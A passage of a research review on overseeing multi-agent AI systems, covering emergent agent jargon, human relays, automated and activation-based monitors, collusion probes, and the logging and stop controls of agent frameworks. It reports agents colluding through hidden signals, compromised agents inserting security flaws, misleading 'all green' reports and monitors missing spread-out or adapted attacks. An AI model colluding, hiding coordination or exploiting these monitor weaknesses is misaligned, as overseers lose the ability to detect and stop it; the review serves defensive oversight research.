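Pei and colleagues acknowledge that compact notation may make auditing harder, and suggest having smaller models write explanations that people can read. Somebody would then have to check that each explanation matched the original. Pei and colleagues don't seem to have tested whether people can read the notations without an explanation.

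Even a complete dictionary of the agents' code may not be enough to interpret their messages. In *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026), two copies of GPT-5.4-mini developed a code over 200 rounds. In each round, the sender had to identify one of four objects using only a few arbitrary letters. In one recorded round, it sent A B A for a small blue circle. It wrote in its own note that this code meant a small *red* circle, but that the target could be worked out by elimination.

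Such ambiguity was common. Among agents that remembered only the last 20 rounds, three quarters of the objects shared a code with another object. The receiver still chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, because it could see which four objects it had to choose from. An outsider who had only the messages and the dictionary would often have been unable to tell which object a message meant.

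Another result from the same study is more encouraging for oversight. In some runs, the software kept a public table of the codes that had worked, which both agents could read. These agents reached 83% accuracy in the last 50 rounds, better than any design without a public table. With a slightly different set of codes, agents with private notebooks later reached 87%, so a public table isn't always necessary for good results. But it would give an overseer a dictionary of their codes, and it didn't make the agents worse at the task.

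### "The ledger remembers"

In September 2026, Emergence, an AI company in New York, reported conventions that agents had formed without being given a game to play or asked to form them. The company runs simulated societies in which agents hold roles, earn and spend money, vote and build up memories. Its *EMERGENCE WORLD* describes the platform as a laboratory for evaluating how agents manage on their own over long periods. The new findings come from eight small groups of agents that the company followed for days or weeks.

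One of the agents' phrases, "the ledger remembers", meant that an agent's actions go on record and will affect its reputation. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), which draws on a Guardian report, agents used the phrase more than 5,000 times, and it spread to agents that nobody had taught it. The groups had about ten members, so if all the uses came from one group, each agent wrote the phrase about 500 times on average, more like a habitual sign-off than new information. In another world, agents called independent reviewers "cold hands".

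Tony Thorne, who directs an archive of slang and new language at King's College London, read the transcripts and compared them to *Finnegans Wake*. He found a mixture of poetic and technical language and standard metaphors. Some press coverage made much stronger claims, including Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026).

The evidence doesn't support that headline. Baronchelli points out that nobody has shown that the agents invented a new language or deliberately hid what they were saying. They compressed some messages and relied on shared metaphors in others, and some of their technical jargon didn't clearly refer to anything. Emergence also ran each world only once, so nobody knows how reliably such phrases would reappear.

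Baronchelli nevertheless expects some conventions to form wherever agents interact repeatedly, remember earlier exchanges and need to coordinate, because shared expressions save them from explaining everything again. The agents that developed their own terms and rules on a message board during OpenAI's tests fit that description.

### Seeing a message and understanding it

Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, concluded that people can observe agents without being able to understand them. The experiment with invented languages supports this more directly than the simulated societies do. Its human participants saw GPT-4o's one-word descriptions in full but chose the right flag only 43% of the time, while another copy of GPT-4o chose correctly 71% of the time.

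The evidence from the simulated societies is weaker, because a text that is baffling at first can become clear with some work. For example, "The ledger remembers" now has a simple explanation in English. Common phrases are probably the easiest to decode, since a reader can compare many uses of them. A term that two agents use only twice, just before making a payment, might remain obscure.

How much this matters depends on when somebody has to understand the message. An investigator can spend a week compiling a dictionary from the transcripts, but a person with 30 seconds to approve a message can't, and deciphering it later won't stop it.

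Ordinary words that agents use in a new sense may be riskier than invented ones. A reader who doesn't recognize "snarp" can ask what it means, but one who sees "green" may think they understand it and merge code that nobody has fully tested. None of these experiments measures how often readers fail to notice that a familiar word has changed its meaning. Jargon that refers to nothing causes a different problem, because confused readers can't tell whether they have missed something important.

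### How a relay keeps language readable

A person who has to decide whether to pass on a message has a reason to find out what it means. When the shop's coder writes "all green", an attentive relay asks what "green" covers, and the coder has to explain. The question may affect later messages too. In the naming game, agents nearly always repeated a name that had worked and dropped one that hadn't. If every message has to go through a person, an expression the person doesn't understand fails in much the same way, and the agents would probably stop using it, even if the person isn't trying to keep the language readable.

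This protection fails when the person relaying messages pastes them without reading them, because they never ask about the jargon. Even a person who reads the messages may learn the jargon and stop noticing it. In the tangram experiment, pairs of people cut their descriptions from 20 words to six, and a newcomer might not have known which figure they meant. Similarly, a relay who has worked with the same agents for months could make the messages readable to themselves but not to other people.

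No published experiment seems to have tested whether relaying keeps agents' language readable, but there is some indirect evidence. Carmeli and colleagues cite a study by Kouwenhoven and colleagues in which people and language models playing games together developed vocabularies closer to human ones than models playing only with each other did. Results from Vaduguru and colleagues' trained models also suggest that a brief language can stay understandable if the listener is a person.

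The most detailed evidence comes from *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Participants described the same tangram in each of 40 rounds. Each round, the software paired them at random, then showed partners each other's descriptions and a score for how similar the two were. The share of AI agents in the group ranged from zero to 75%.

When agents made up 12.5% of a group, the final descriptions were 8% more alike than in an all-human group. They were 23% less alike when a third of the group were agents, and 14.5% less alike when half were. At 75% agents, agreement was strong again, but the content had changed. About 80% of the final descriptions used an analogy to something in the real world when there were few agents, compared with only 5% at 75% agents. Typical words changed from ones like "rabbit" and "sit" to ones like "triangle" and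 "asymmetrical".

People kept the descriptions human when they were a large majority of the group, but not when they made up only 25% of it. In that minority, they could still read the agents' descriptions, which were in plain English, but they had lost influence over how the group described the figure. Chen and colleagues argue from earlier research that descriptions like the agents' are harder for new members to adopt.

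A person relaying messages among three agents also makes up a quarter of the team, but is in a much stronger position because they are the first to read every message. In the groups with 75% agents, an agent's partner was another agent about three quarters of the time, so agents could reinforce each other's wording. To test whether a human relay is enough to keep messages understandable to people, researchers could let the same agents work together for many rounds with and without a relay, then ask people new to the project what the messages meant.

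Agents' instructions also affect whose language a group adopts. In groups where a third of the members were agents, Chen and colleagues told some agents to adopt more of their partners' wording. This reduced the agents' influence on the ideas in the shared description relative to their influence on its vocabulary, and didn't significantly weaken agreement. Developers who remove the human relay could perhaps keep some of its benefit by telling agents to follow people's wording, as long as people still write enough for the agents to follow.

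## Tests of automated monitors that read agents' messages

When no person relays messages between agents, another model can still read them. Such a monitor doesn't get tired and can read thousands of messages an hour, so it could in principle restore the review points lost when agents message each other directly. How well this works depends heavily on what the monitor can see and how rare bad messages are.

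### How a monitor handles a message

In the simplest design, the harness shows each message to the monitor before delivering it. The monitor returns a score, for example from 0 (harmless) to 1 (malicious), and the operator chooses a threshold. The harness delivers messages that score below the threshold and can block a higher-scoring message, hold it for a person to review, or halt the agent that sent it.

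A monitor that saw only the shop tester's advice to turn off the signature check might well recognise a risky request. It would also need the planner's instructions to notice that the coder's change to the text-cleaning function went beyond the coder's task. It would need the record of which tests had run to question the claim of "all green".

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) measures a monitor's miss rate, which is the share of bad cases it passes, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases it flags. A missed message reaches the next agent as if nobody had checked it. A false alarm interrupts useful work or takes up a reviewer's time, and too many can overwhelm the reviewer.

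False alarms are much more disruptive if each one stops an agent. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports a monitor threshold that flagged 5% of harmless actions. Reviewing that many flags may be tolerable, but 59% of whole runs contained at least one. An operator who halted the agent at every flag would interrupt most runs, and would need a much stricter threshold to avoid this.

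### Why most alarms are false

Suppose agents send 10,000 messages, of which 10 are bad. A monitor catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bad messages | 9 | 1 |
| 9,990 harmless messages | about 100 | about 9,890 |

The monitor raises about 109 alarms, and only 9 of them (8%) are real. It is still useful, because at 30 seconds each, a person could check the alarms in under an hour, while reading all 10,000 messages would take 83 hours. The reviewer also sees one bad message in 12 instead of one in 1,000, which should make it easier to stay alert. But if the reviewer caught only 60% of the real alarms, roughly the rate in Yan's experiment, the monitor and the reviewer together would stop about five of the ten bad messages.

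When bad messages are this rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of alarms that are real far more than catching the last few bad messages does. If a monitor caught all ten bad messages, still only 9% of its alarms would be real. If it caught nine and its false alarm rate fell to 0.1%, nearly half of its alarms would be real.

Published results can look better than this because their tests contain a larger share of bad cases. *StepShield* (2026) reports that a model judge caught 95.4% of rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. In its test set, 8.1% of runs were rogue, so 60% of the alarms were real. If only one run in 1,000 were rogue, less than 2% of the same judge's alarms would be real.

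Operators can't know in advance how common attacks will be, but they have plenty of harmless traffic. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* therefore recommends using harmless traffic alone to set the alarm threshold. It also points out that if a monitor has a fixed set of scores and gives the highest one to 2% of harmless messages, no threshold can bring the false alarm rate below 2% without turning the alarm off.

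### ORBIT

In *ORBIT*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) built a test bed for combining different teams of agents, attacks and defences. It covers web browsing, coding, desktop software, customer service and resource sharing, although they tested only some of the possible combinations. In the most informative test, agents running GPT-5.4 fixed separate faults in the same codebase. In some runs, one agent had secret orders to add a security flaw, and in others two agents had secret orders to add one together.

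The researchers compared four defences. The simplest was a warning in the agents' instructions. The second was a monitor that judged each message or action without context. It ran on GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model than the agents', and blocked anything it scored at 0.5 or above. The third, the "guardian", used the same model and threshold but also saw everything the agent had written before. The last was a summariser, a model without tools that read the results of the agents' commands and passed on only a summary.

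| Defence | Compromised agent succeeded | Colluding pair succeeded | Faults fixed in ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% | 56% |
| Warning | 64% | 40% | 63% |
| Single-message monitor | 12% | 30% | 52% |
| Guardian | 12% | 34% | 58% |
| Summariser | 48% | 24% | 47% |

Each figure comes from 50 runs, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the 60-point drop for a compromised agent is too large for that. Evidently, a small model with no context can stop much of what a larger model tries to do if the individual actions look suspicious.

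Neither monitor helped against the colluding pair. Checks on single messages can miss harm that is spread over several agents. The guardian kept a separate history for each agent and never examined the two agents' work together, so its failure doesn't show that more context is useless. The warning signs that Hagag and colleagues wrote for the monitors cover injected instructions and compromised agents but not collusion, which may partly explain why the monitors failed. *SAIGuard* (2026) proposes a monitor that treats the whole team as a network. It simulates how an incoming message might spread and intervenes before the message takes effect if the result differs from harmless patterns.

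The operator can trade protection for fewer interruptions by raising the threshold. For the single-message monitor, the results were:

| Blocking threshold | Compromised agent succeeded | Wrong blocks in 50 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 27 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 10 |
| 0.9 | 30% | 3 |

At the lowest threshold, the monitor wrongly blocked something in 28% of ordinary runs. Little work was lost, because the agents usually found another way to do the same thing. They fixed slightly fewer faults, but the difference could be due to chance. The summariser had a clearer effect, reducing the share of faults fixed by about nine percentage points, with or without an attack, because its summaries left out details that the agents needed.

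A warning can work about as well as a monitor and is much cheaper. Web-browsing agents running Qwen3-235B complied with users' harmful requests 36% of the time when working as a team under an orchestrator, compared with 17% for a single agent. The single-message monitor cut the team's rate to 10%, and the warning cut it to 7%. But the same kind of warning had almost no effect on the compromised coding agent, whose own instructions were to cause harm.

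### Catching confused agents

Monitors can also look for honest mistakes. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) uses "rogue" for an agent that derails its team, usually because it is confused, and its tests involved no attacker. The monitor measured how unsure an agent was when it chose its next action and did not consider what the agents' messages meant.

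A language model gives each possible next word a probability. If the agent is about to name a suspect and one name has nearly all the probability, it is confident. If several names are about equally likely, it is guessing. One standard measure of this uncertainty is entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of option i. Entropy is zero when one option is certain and about 2.3 when ten options are equally likely. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from entropy, two related statistics and the number of turns whether the team would succeed. When the predicted chance of success was too low, the software erased the latest conversation and let the agents start it again.

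The tests used three games. In the first, one agent had a description of the culprit and had to question another agent that had information about the suspects. In the second, all the agents had information about the suspects and pooled their clues about the culprit. In the third, agents shared a stock of fish and had to avoid using it up over 12 rounds.

| Game | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
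| Questioning a partner | +6.1 points | +10.6 points | +10.3 points |
| Pooling clues | +4.1 points | +7.0 points | +4.5 points |
| Sharing fish | Efficiency rose from 69% to 76% | Not tested | Survival rose from 35% to 55% |

The first two rows show the change in the share of games won. The fishing test had only 20 games per condition, so both of its results could be chance. (It also used a different version of Qwen.)

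With one restart, the questioning game took 1.6 times as many turns on average, and pooling clues took 1.4 times as many. But the extra turns don't seem to explain the gains. In the questioning game, Qwen won 60% of games without a monitor and 70% with a good one. With a poor monitor, games were about as long as with the good one, but Qwen won only 62%, so the restarts have to come at the right moment. Redoing only the confused agent's step didn't improve results, perhaps because the misleading messages were still in the conversation.

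Barbi and colleagues also examined 50 alarms from the questioning game. In 48% of them, an agent had shared false information. In another 28%, an agent kept repeating a question, lost track of its role or forgot something it had been told. The researchers found no clear fault in the remaining 24%. A wrong alarm does little harm in a game that can restart, but it would be more disruptive if the agents had already sent an email or deleted a file.

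A human relay might notice a repeated question but couldn't see these probabilities. But the monitor needs examples of past successes and failures at the same kind of task, which a new team of agents wouldn't have.

### Reading internal activity instead of words

Other monitors read a model's internal states, called *activations*, which might reveal a problem that the message doesn't.

In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of agents doing harmless work and averaged them. Their monitor, AcMAS, flags an agent whose activations differ too much from that average. They compared AcMAS with monitors that analyse who sends what to whom. They scored each monitor by F1, which combines the share of bad agents caught with the share of flagged agents that are bad. A perfect monitor scores 1.

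When agents worked in fixed rounds, AcMAS scored 0.94 on average and the best of the other monitors scored 0.71. When each agent worked at its own pace, as in most real teams, AcMAS scored 0.93 and the other monitor fell to 0.43, according to the paper's detailed results. (Its abstract gives 0.38.)

AcMAS can also push a flagged agent's activations back towards the average and have it rewrite its message. Teams then produced a final output 98% of the time, compared with 83% when another monitor removed the suspected agents, since a team may depend on each member's role. The check added less than 1% to the models' running time, and each correction added about 12%.

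These scores need the same caution as the earlier example. AcMAS wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of harmless cases in tests where up to 40% of the agents were compromised. If one case in 1,000 were bad and the false alarm rate were 5%, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) used *probes*, small classifiers trained on a model's activations, and combined the scores of all the agents in a group. They report AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On a task where agents colluded through hidden signals, their best method reached 0.99 to 1.00 with each of four models. Models that read only the transcript couldn't tell colluding groups from harmless ones unless they had seen examples, and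 even then Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 colluding groups.

The researchers had told those agents to collude. They also tried the probes on agents that had started colluding without instructions, but the probes worked only partly. In one such setting, the agents mentioned their coordination in 2 of 229 episodes, so a person relaying the messages would have had very little evidence of it.

### What the probes detect

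An agent that colludes when told to has both read the instruction and decided to follow it, while an ordinary agent has done neither. To separate the effect of reading the instruction from the effect of following it, Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, added agents that received the instruction and refused. They rebuilt AcMAS's detection method from its description, and it flagged 88% of the colluders, 85% of the refusers, and 76% of agents that had been coordinating for an honest reason. The monitor was mostly detecting which agents had received extra instructions.

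In these tests, simulated committees discussed a decision for four rounds and then voted. Many monitors did well if they could see the votes, but so did a simple rule that flagged any vote for the colluders' option. The table shows how many attempts at collusion each monitor caught before the vote, when an operator could still have intervened. Each monitor was allowed to flag 1% of the harmless discussions.

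| Monitor | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Text classifier based on word counts | 20% |
| Fine-tuned text classifier | 18% |
| Two language models reading the discussion | 10% and 25% |
| Probe trained by Rose and colleagues' method | 6% |
| Probe also trained on refusers and other harmless agents | 86% |
| Probe trained on agents that chose freely whether to collude | 45% |

The 86% is less impressive than it looks, because the probe's AUROC for telling colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61 when Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and the private messages from what the model had read. The probe trained on free choices scored 0.73 under the same conditions, so the activations do seem to contain some trace of the decision.

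A monitor that detects instructions could still be useful. If an injected instruction is spreading through a team, an operator would want to know which agents have received it, including those that refused it. But halting every agent on that list would also stop many that had not followed the instruction.

The committees also show that public discussion can contain little evidence of collusion. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the target option before the vote. Even an idealised monitor that knew each agent's public position in every round would have caught only 5% of attempts, and there is no reason to think a person reading the same discussion could do much better.

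Operators can use these monitors only on models whose activations they can access. That rules out most models rented from another company and any agent that belongs to someone else.

### Checking only the riskiest actions

Reading everything with a capable model is expensive. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) reduces the cost by checking in two stages. Simple rules first select actions that might be risky, such as sending data out soon after reading a sensitive file. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then examines each selected action together with what the agent did before, and can block it. The same model had written the rules by studying earlier mistakes.

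They tested this on recordings of agents doing office tasks in a simulated company.

| | Every action checked | Selected actions checked |
|---|---|---|
| Model checks per run | 8.2 | 2.3 |
| Tokens per run | 47,800 | 14,600 |
| Unsafe runs detected | 81.5% | 72.8% |
| Safe runs wrongly flagged | 11.8% | 5.9% |

The two-stage method used 69% fewer tokens and detected somewhat less. It raised half as many false alarms, probably in part because it made fewer checks and so had fewer chances to make a mistake. But the difference was only four runs, and on a separate set of recordings the method wrongly flagged 24.2% of the safe ones.

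Claude's provider sometimes refused to process a request because the recording contained harmful material, and the researchers counted each refusal as an alarm. Without these alarms, the two-stage method would have detected at least 55.6% of unsafe runs. Treating a refusal as an alarm is sensible in practice, but the operator can't tell from a refusal what was wrong.

The first stage can also miss things that a person would see. Ten unsafe runs were detected only when the model checked every action, and in five of them the rules had skipped the important step. Two of those steps were clicks in a web browser. The recordings included only the button's number, so the rules couldn't detect what the agent had clicked.

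Zhang, Yang and Xu also set up two simulated teams of agents. In one, an outsider tried to obtain a secret key, and in the other, a compromised agent tried to have a data store destroyed. Both methods caught all 20 attacks and raised no false alarms in 20 harmless runs, but the two-stage method used over 80% fewer tokens. The harmless runs contained little that looked risky, so they were an easy test for false alarms.

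### Realistic traffic and expected attacks

None of these tests used messages from a company's working agents. ORBIT's coding tasks came closest. They used real faults from open-source projects, but the researchers added the attacks. The office recordings came from real models in an invented company, and over half of the test runs were unsafe. The other tests used games, quiz questions and imaginary committees.

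Most of the monitors were also set up with some information about what to look for. ORBIT's monitors can run with a list of signs for the particular attack in the experiment, or with a general checklist. Xu and colleagues based their picture of normal behaviour on harmless runs, but used known attacks to adjust the monitor's settings. The two-stage method's rules came from training on mistakes on the same benchmark, although the final test used new tasks. Before that training, the method detected only 37% of unsafe runs, so it might miss many of them if an operator installed it without suitable examples.

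The tests of the probes were harder. Rose and colleagues trained theirs on committee discussions and used them in quite different settings without retraining. Mohsin and Rahman tested theirs on scenarios and instruction wordings that were left out of training. But the agents in the main tests were following instructions the researchers had written.

Real attackers would also adapt to the monitor. ORBIT's attacks used fixed templates, which Hagag and colleagues say probably made the defences look better than they are. In an experiment that Mohsin and Rahman describe, a probe detected fewer colluding agents at the same threshold after the agents learned that it was monitoring them.

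### Monitors and human relays compared

No one appears to have tested a monitor and a human relay on the same messages between agents. The closest comparison is Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, in which the automated check did far better than people. The table compares what the monitors in this section did with the five things a person in the channel can do.

| Function | Attentive human relay | Monitor |
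|---|---|---|
| See each message | Reads a limited number, but sees the whole exchange | Can read every message, but often only one message or one agent at a time |
| Stop it | Can stop anything that seems wrong, including for reasons nobody wrote down | Blocks whatever scores above the threshold, at any hour |
| Rewrite it | Can correct a message or add missing facts | Usually can't; a summariser can, but loses detail |
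| Say who sent it and why | Knows the sender and can ask for a reason | Can record the sender, a score and a short explanation |
| Slow the exchange | Always does | Adds a delay for each check, usually a short one |

Monitors have the clearest advantage over people in stopping messages that look suspicious by themselves, but people are better at catching messages that are wrong only because of something outside the conversation. For example, a monitor couldn't take into account that a shop's login page broke last month unless somebody had included that in its input.

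The two-stage method produces an incident report that cites the records behind its verdict, so an investigator can check them, while a probe gives only a number. Both leave a record made at the time, whereas a person who approved a message may later struggle to say what influenced them.

Monitors don't reliably slow agents down. In one ORBIT test, the checks took so long that agents had time for only about 40% of their turns, and the researchers excluded those results. But operators will try to make monitors faster than that. In the contagion calculations, limiting contacts protected a team even when nobody read the messages, so an operator who replaces a person with a fast monitor may also need to limit how many messages each agent can send.

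## What deployed multi-agent systems record and let people stop

Monitors and human reviewers depend on the software that connects the agents. It has to show them each message or keep a copy, and it has to let them stop the exchange. Companies describe these features in their documentation, which is a good guide to what a product can do but not to how customers have set it up.

### Three frameworks and a protocol

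In a Claude Code agent team, the software reports a message as sent only after writing it to the recipient's mailbox file. The mailbox files are apparently temporary, because they are stored under the same path as the team's configuration folder, which Anthropic says Claude Code removes when the session ends. That leaves each agent's transcript, which the software keeps for a period the user can set. A transcript should contain every message its agent sent or received, but it covers only that agent. To follow a discussion among five teammates afterwards, somebody would have to piece it together from several transcripts.

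While the team is running, the user can open any teammate's transcript, press Escape to interrupt what it is doing, or press another key to stop it altogether. The user can also ask the lead agent to shut a teammate down. This is a weaker control because the lead only sends a request, which the teammate can refuse with an explanation.

Messaging is hard to switch off. Developers can list tools that a type of agent may not use, but teammates running in the main terminal, which is the default, keep the messaging tool even if it is on that list. Developers can also write scripts that check agents' work, but the three checks that Anthropic lists for teams run when an agent creates a task, completes a task or is about to go idle, and none runs when an agent sends a message. Once a user has turned the teams feature on, a team can form without anyone asking for it. Claude sometimes names a helper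 so that it can message the helper later, and a named helper starts as a teammate.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, records each run by default. According to *Tracing*, in the SDK's documentation, the record contains the model's output, the tools it called and the handoffs between agents, including the full text of inputs and outputs. Developers can leave out the text, or turn tracing off for one run or for all of them. Organisations that use OpenAI's models under a policy of zero data retention can't use tracing, so they have to build their own record if they want one.

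A person can step in when an agent tries to use a tool that the developer has marked as needing approval. In the example in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the run pauses when a customer-support agent tries to cancel an order. The sample program then prints a notice that approval is required and approves the cancellation itself. The example is presumably meant to show how the commands work, but if a developer copied it unchanged, the program would approve such requests without asking a person.

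The same approval mechanism covers the whole run, including tools that belong to an agent further down the chain, according to OpenAI's *휴먼인더루프 (HITL)*, the Korean guide to human approval. The program can save a paused run and resume it after somebody decides. For some types of tool, developers can also supply code that makes the decision without pausing the run.

According to its documentation as of February 2026, Strands Agents, an open-source framework from Amazon Web Services, lets a tool or a developer's script interrupt a run, but the script can do so only just before a tool call. A person could therefore check a message before delivery if the agents sent messages by calling a tool, but not if the framework passed one agent's output straight to the next.

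Agent2Agent works differently because it connects agents that may belong to different companies. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* describes commands for sending and streaming messages, but none for fetching or listing past messages. Tasks are easier to look up, and the Agentic AI Foundation lists a history among the parts of a task, so messages that belong to a task may be recoverable from that history. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* says that only the authenticated caller can see a task. An overseer who isn't the caller, such as an auditor at a third company, would need one of the two sides to share its records.

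Even a complete copy of the messages can omit what an agent read. The protocol allows a message to consist of a web address, and a log would then keep the link but not the page the other agent found there.

The caller can ask the other agent to cancel a task, and Google Cloud notes that updates should then stop if the agent supports cancellation. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, the reference for a newer version, describes the command only as cancelling a task in progress. In either version, cancelling can't take back a message the other agent has already acted on.

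| | Record of messages | Where a person can approve | How a person can stop an exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code teams | In each agent's transcript | Edits and commands | Interrupt or stop any teammate from the keyboard |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | In the trace, with full text by default | Tools that the developer has marked | Refuse an approval while the run is paused |
| Agent2Agent | No command to list past messages; tasks have a history | Left to the software at each end | Ask the other agent to cancel the task |

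In the frameworks covered here, approval mostly applies to actions, so the tester's advice about the signature check could reach the coder without anyone approving it. Developers can have a person review messages too, by making "send a message" a tool that needs approval or by pausing at every handoff, which LangGraph allows. Either change would bring back the delays that direct messaging was supposed to remove.

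### Thirty products in the AI Agent Index

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents, including Claude Code, ChatGPT Agent and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They filled in 45 fields for each agent, using public material available by the end of 2025 and demos where they could. They did not test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

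| What the documentation describes | Agents |
|---|---|
| Detailed record of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summary of the reasoning, without a detailed record of tool use | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No way to stop the agent, although it acts on its own | 4 |
| Support for Agent2Agent | 6 |

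The third row may be less alarming than it looks, because "usage monitoring" seems to refer partly to how much of an allowance the user has spent, which has little to do with oversight. The figures on stopping are more useful. Two of the four products without a documented stop control, IBM watsonx and n8n, are also among six business products that can start work when an email arrives or a database changes, and then carry it out without human involvement. A stop control matters more when nobody started the agent by hand, because it may be running unwatched. Both products may have a stop control that Staufer and colleagues didn't find because it isn't in the public documentation.

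On some business platforms, users can stop an agent only by stopping all the agents at once or withdrawing the whole deployment. A person who suspects one message may hesitate to do either, since both would interrupt every other job.

Approval can also depend on how an agent starts. When a customer sets up an agent in HubSpot's Breeze, its actions require approval by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval.

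The six products that support Agent2Agent are the most clearly equipped to exchange messages with other companies' agents. All six are business platforms, the group that publishes the least about safety. Information was missing for 66% of business platforms' safety fields, compared with 44% for chat products.

The Index includes little about those exchanges because it describes agents one at a time. It also leaves out developers' toolkits, such as the Agents SDK, and systems that companies build for their own use. Many multi-agent systems are presumably built with such toolkits or for internal use.

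### Fifty published loops

A coding agent can work for hours from a written specification of what starts the job, how to check the result and when to stop. Developers call such a specification a loop. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) classified all 50 loops in the Loop Library, a public catalogue. Of these, 36% included human approval, mostly before destructive or financial actions, or actions that affected live systems or the outside world.

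That figure is very weak evidence about messages between agents, because a single agent did all the work in 39 of the 50 loops. In nine others, one agent produced the work and another checked it, and the remaining two had a manager with helpers. The 18 loops with human approval could all be among the 39 with a single agent.

The catalogue shows where developers think a person is worth the delay. A person starts the loop in 78% of cases, and someone approves a risky step in about a third. But only one loop relies mainly on a person to check whether the work is correct. Half use a check that a computer can decide with certainty, such as whether a test passes. This works well for a coder fixing a fault, but it wouldn't catch the shop's misleading "all green" unless the developer had included the login tests.

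Macedo did not run these published recipes or observe people using them. Users can add or delete approval steps.

### Failures that arise between agents

Cemri and colleagues' *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) gives the best-known classification of failures in teams of agents. They had experts read about 150 recorded runs of agent teams working on set tasks, such as writing software, and sorted the failures into 14 types. According to Reid and colleagues, roughly one in three of these failures arose between agents. An agent might say one thing and do another, drift from the task, fail to ask about something unclear, or withhold information that another agent needed.

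Some of these failures are easier to see in a log than others. A person who reads the messages can see a team drifting off its task, but can't see what an agent has left out. Suppose the shop's coder knows that its change affects the login page but tells the tester only that "the fix is in". The message looks complete, and somebody would have to compare it with the coder's own transcript to find the omission. A human relay who had read the planner's instructions and knew the shop might ask what else had changed, but only on a hunch.

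Reid and colleagues recommend that agents fill in a fixed form when handing over work. For an insurance claim, it might contain the claim number, the policy number, the date, the amount and the supporting documents. Software can check that every field is there, and each form is a natural place to keep a record. A field headed "other parts of the program affected" would have prompted the shop's coder to mention the login page. Forms only help with omissions their designer expected, though, and two companies can read the same field differently. Reid and colleagues give "deadline" and "authorised" as examples.

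The share may not carry over to companies' systems. Cemri and colleagues studied research frameworks such as MetaGPT and ChatDev, running on models that are now old, with no attacker involved. Better models may misunderstand each other less often, but larger teams of agents have more opportunities to do so.

### One organisation, several, or nobody in charge

Who can read and stop messages depends on who controls the agents at each end. Reid and colleagues divide systems into three tiers by the rules all the agents share.

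| Tier | Who can see the messages | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | That organisation, if it keeps the records | That organisation |
| Several organisations under shared rules | Each sees its own side; a shared platform can see more if the members have built one | Each can stop its own agents; a platform can delay or pause exchanges |
| Open environment with no common rules | Each sees its own side, and may not know whose agent is at the other end | Each can stop only its own agents |

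Oversight is easiest when one organisation runs all the agents, because it can log everything and halt anything. But when it stops an orchestrator, the agents the orchestrator started may keep running unsupervised unless the shutdown signal also reaches them. Reid and colleagues suggest building systems so that it does, and giving each agent a time limit in case the signal fails.

Even a complete log may not be enough to work out what happened. Reid and colleagues describe three ways that tracing a failure to its cause can go wrong. The record may have gaps. It may be complete but contain so many steps that reviewers can't tell which one was decisive. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from several actions that were each reasonable, like the shop's two requests that together published its customer list. Better records help in the first two cases, but they can't reveal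 a decisive step in the third.

The planted line about the signature check shows how much work such a reconstruction takes. The coder's transcript would show that the advice came from the tester, and the tester's transcript would include the package log among everything else it had read. A reviewer could read each transcript by itself, but would have to know to connect them to find the explanation. Software could make that easier by tagging each piece of text with its origin and keeping the tag as agents pass the text on. The coder would then have received the advice labeled as coming from an outside package.

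If the tester belonged to another company, the shop would have only the tester's message. The package log would be in the other company's records, which aren't linked to the shop's by default. Reid and colleagues propose that the companies agree on a shared way of identifying agents, and that each one cryptographically signs its own part of the record. The signature commits a company to what it has recorded, but doesn't prove that the recorded action took place.

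Stopping an exchange is also harder, because a company can't reverse a commitment to another company by itself. In one of the report's examples, a company's purchasing agent is allowed to spend up to $20,000. During several days of negotiation, its manager corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one, and the company has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. Reid and colleagues suggest checking again just before the deal and adding a cooling-off period after it. The cooling-off period gives people time to notice a problem, as a slow human relay used to.

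A company can also end up in this position without deciding to. If it builds a service agent for human customers and a customer sends their own agent, two agents with different owners exchange messages, and the company can see only its own agent.

**Open environments.** No platform sits between the participants, so nobody can see the whole exchange or halt it. Reid and colleagues would like a mechanism similar to the one stock exchanges use to suspend trading when prices fall too fast, but it would have to work across services that no single operator runs. They also doubt whether an operator that triggered a general halt would be legally protected. For now, they advise organisations to treat every unknown agent as potentially hostile, and either to limit their own agent to a few narrow actions or to join voluntary schemes for checking who they are dealing with.

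The three tiers come from a review of research and consultation with people in industry. Reid and colleagues did not measure how often each kind of failure happens. The tiers are most useful for working out what a given log could contain.

### What operators report about their own monitoring

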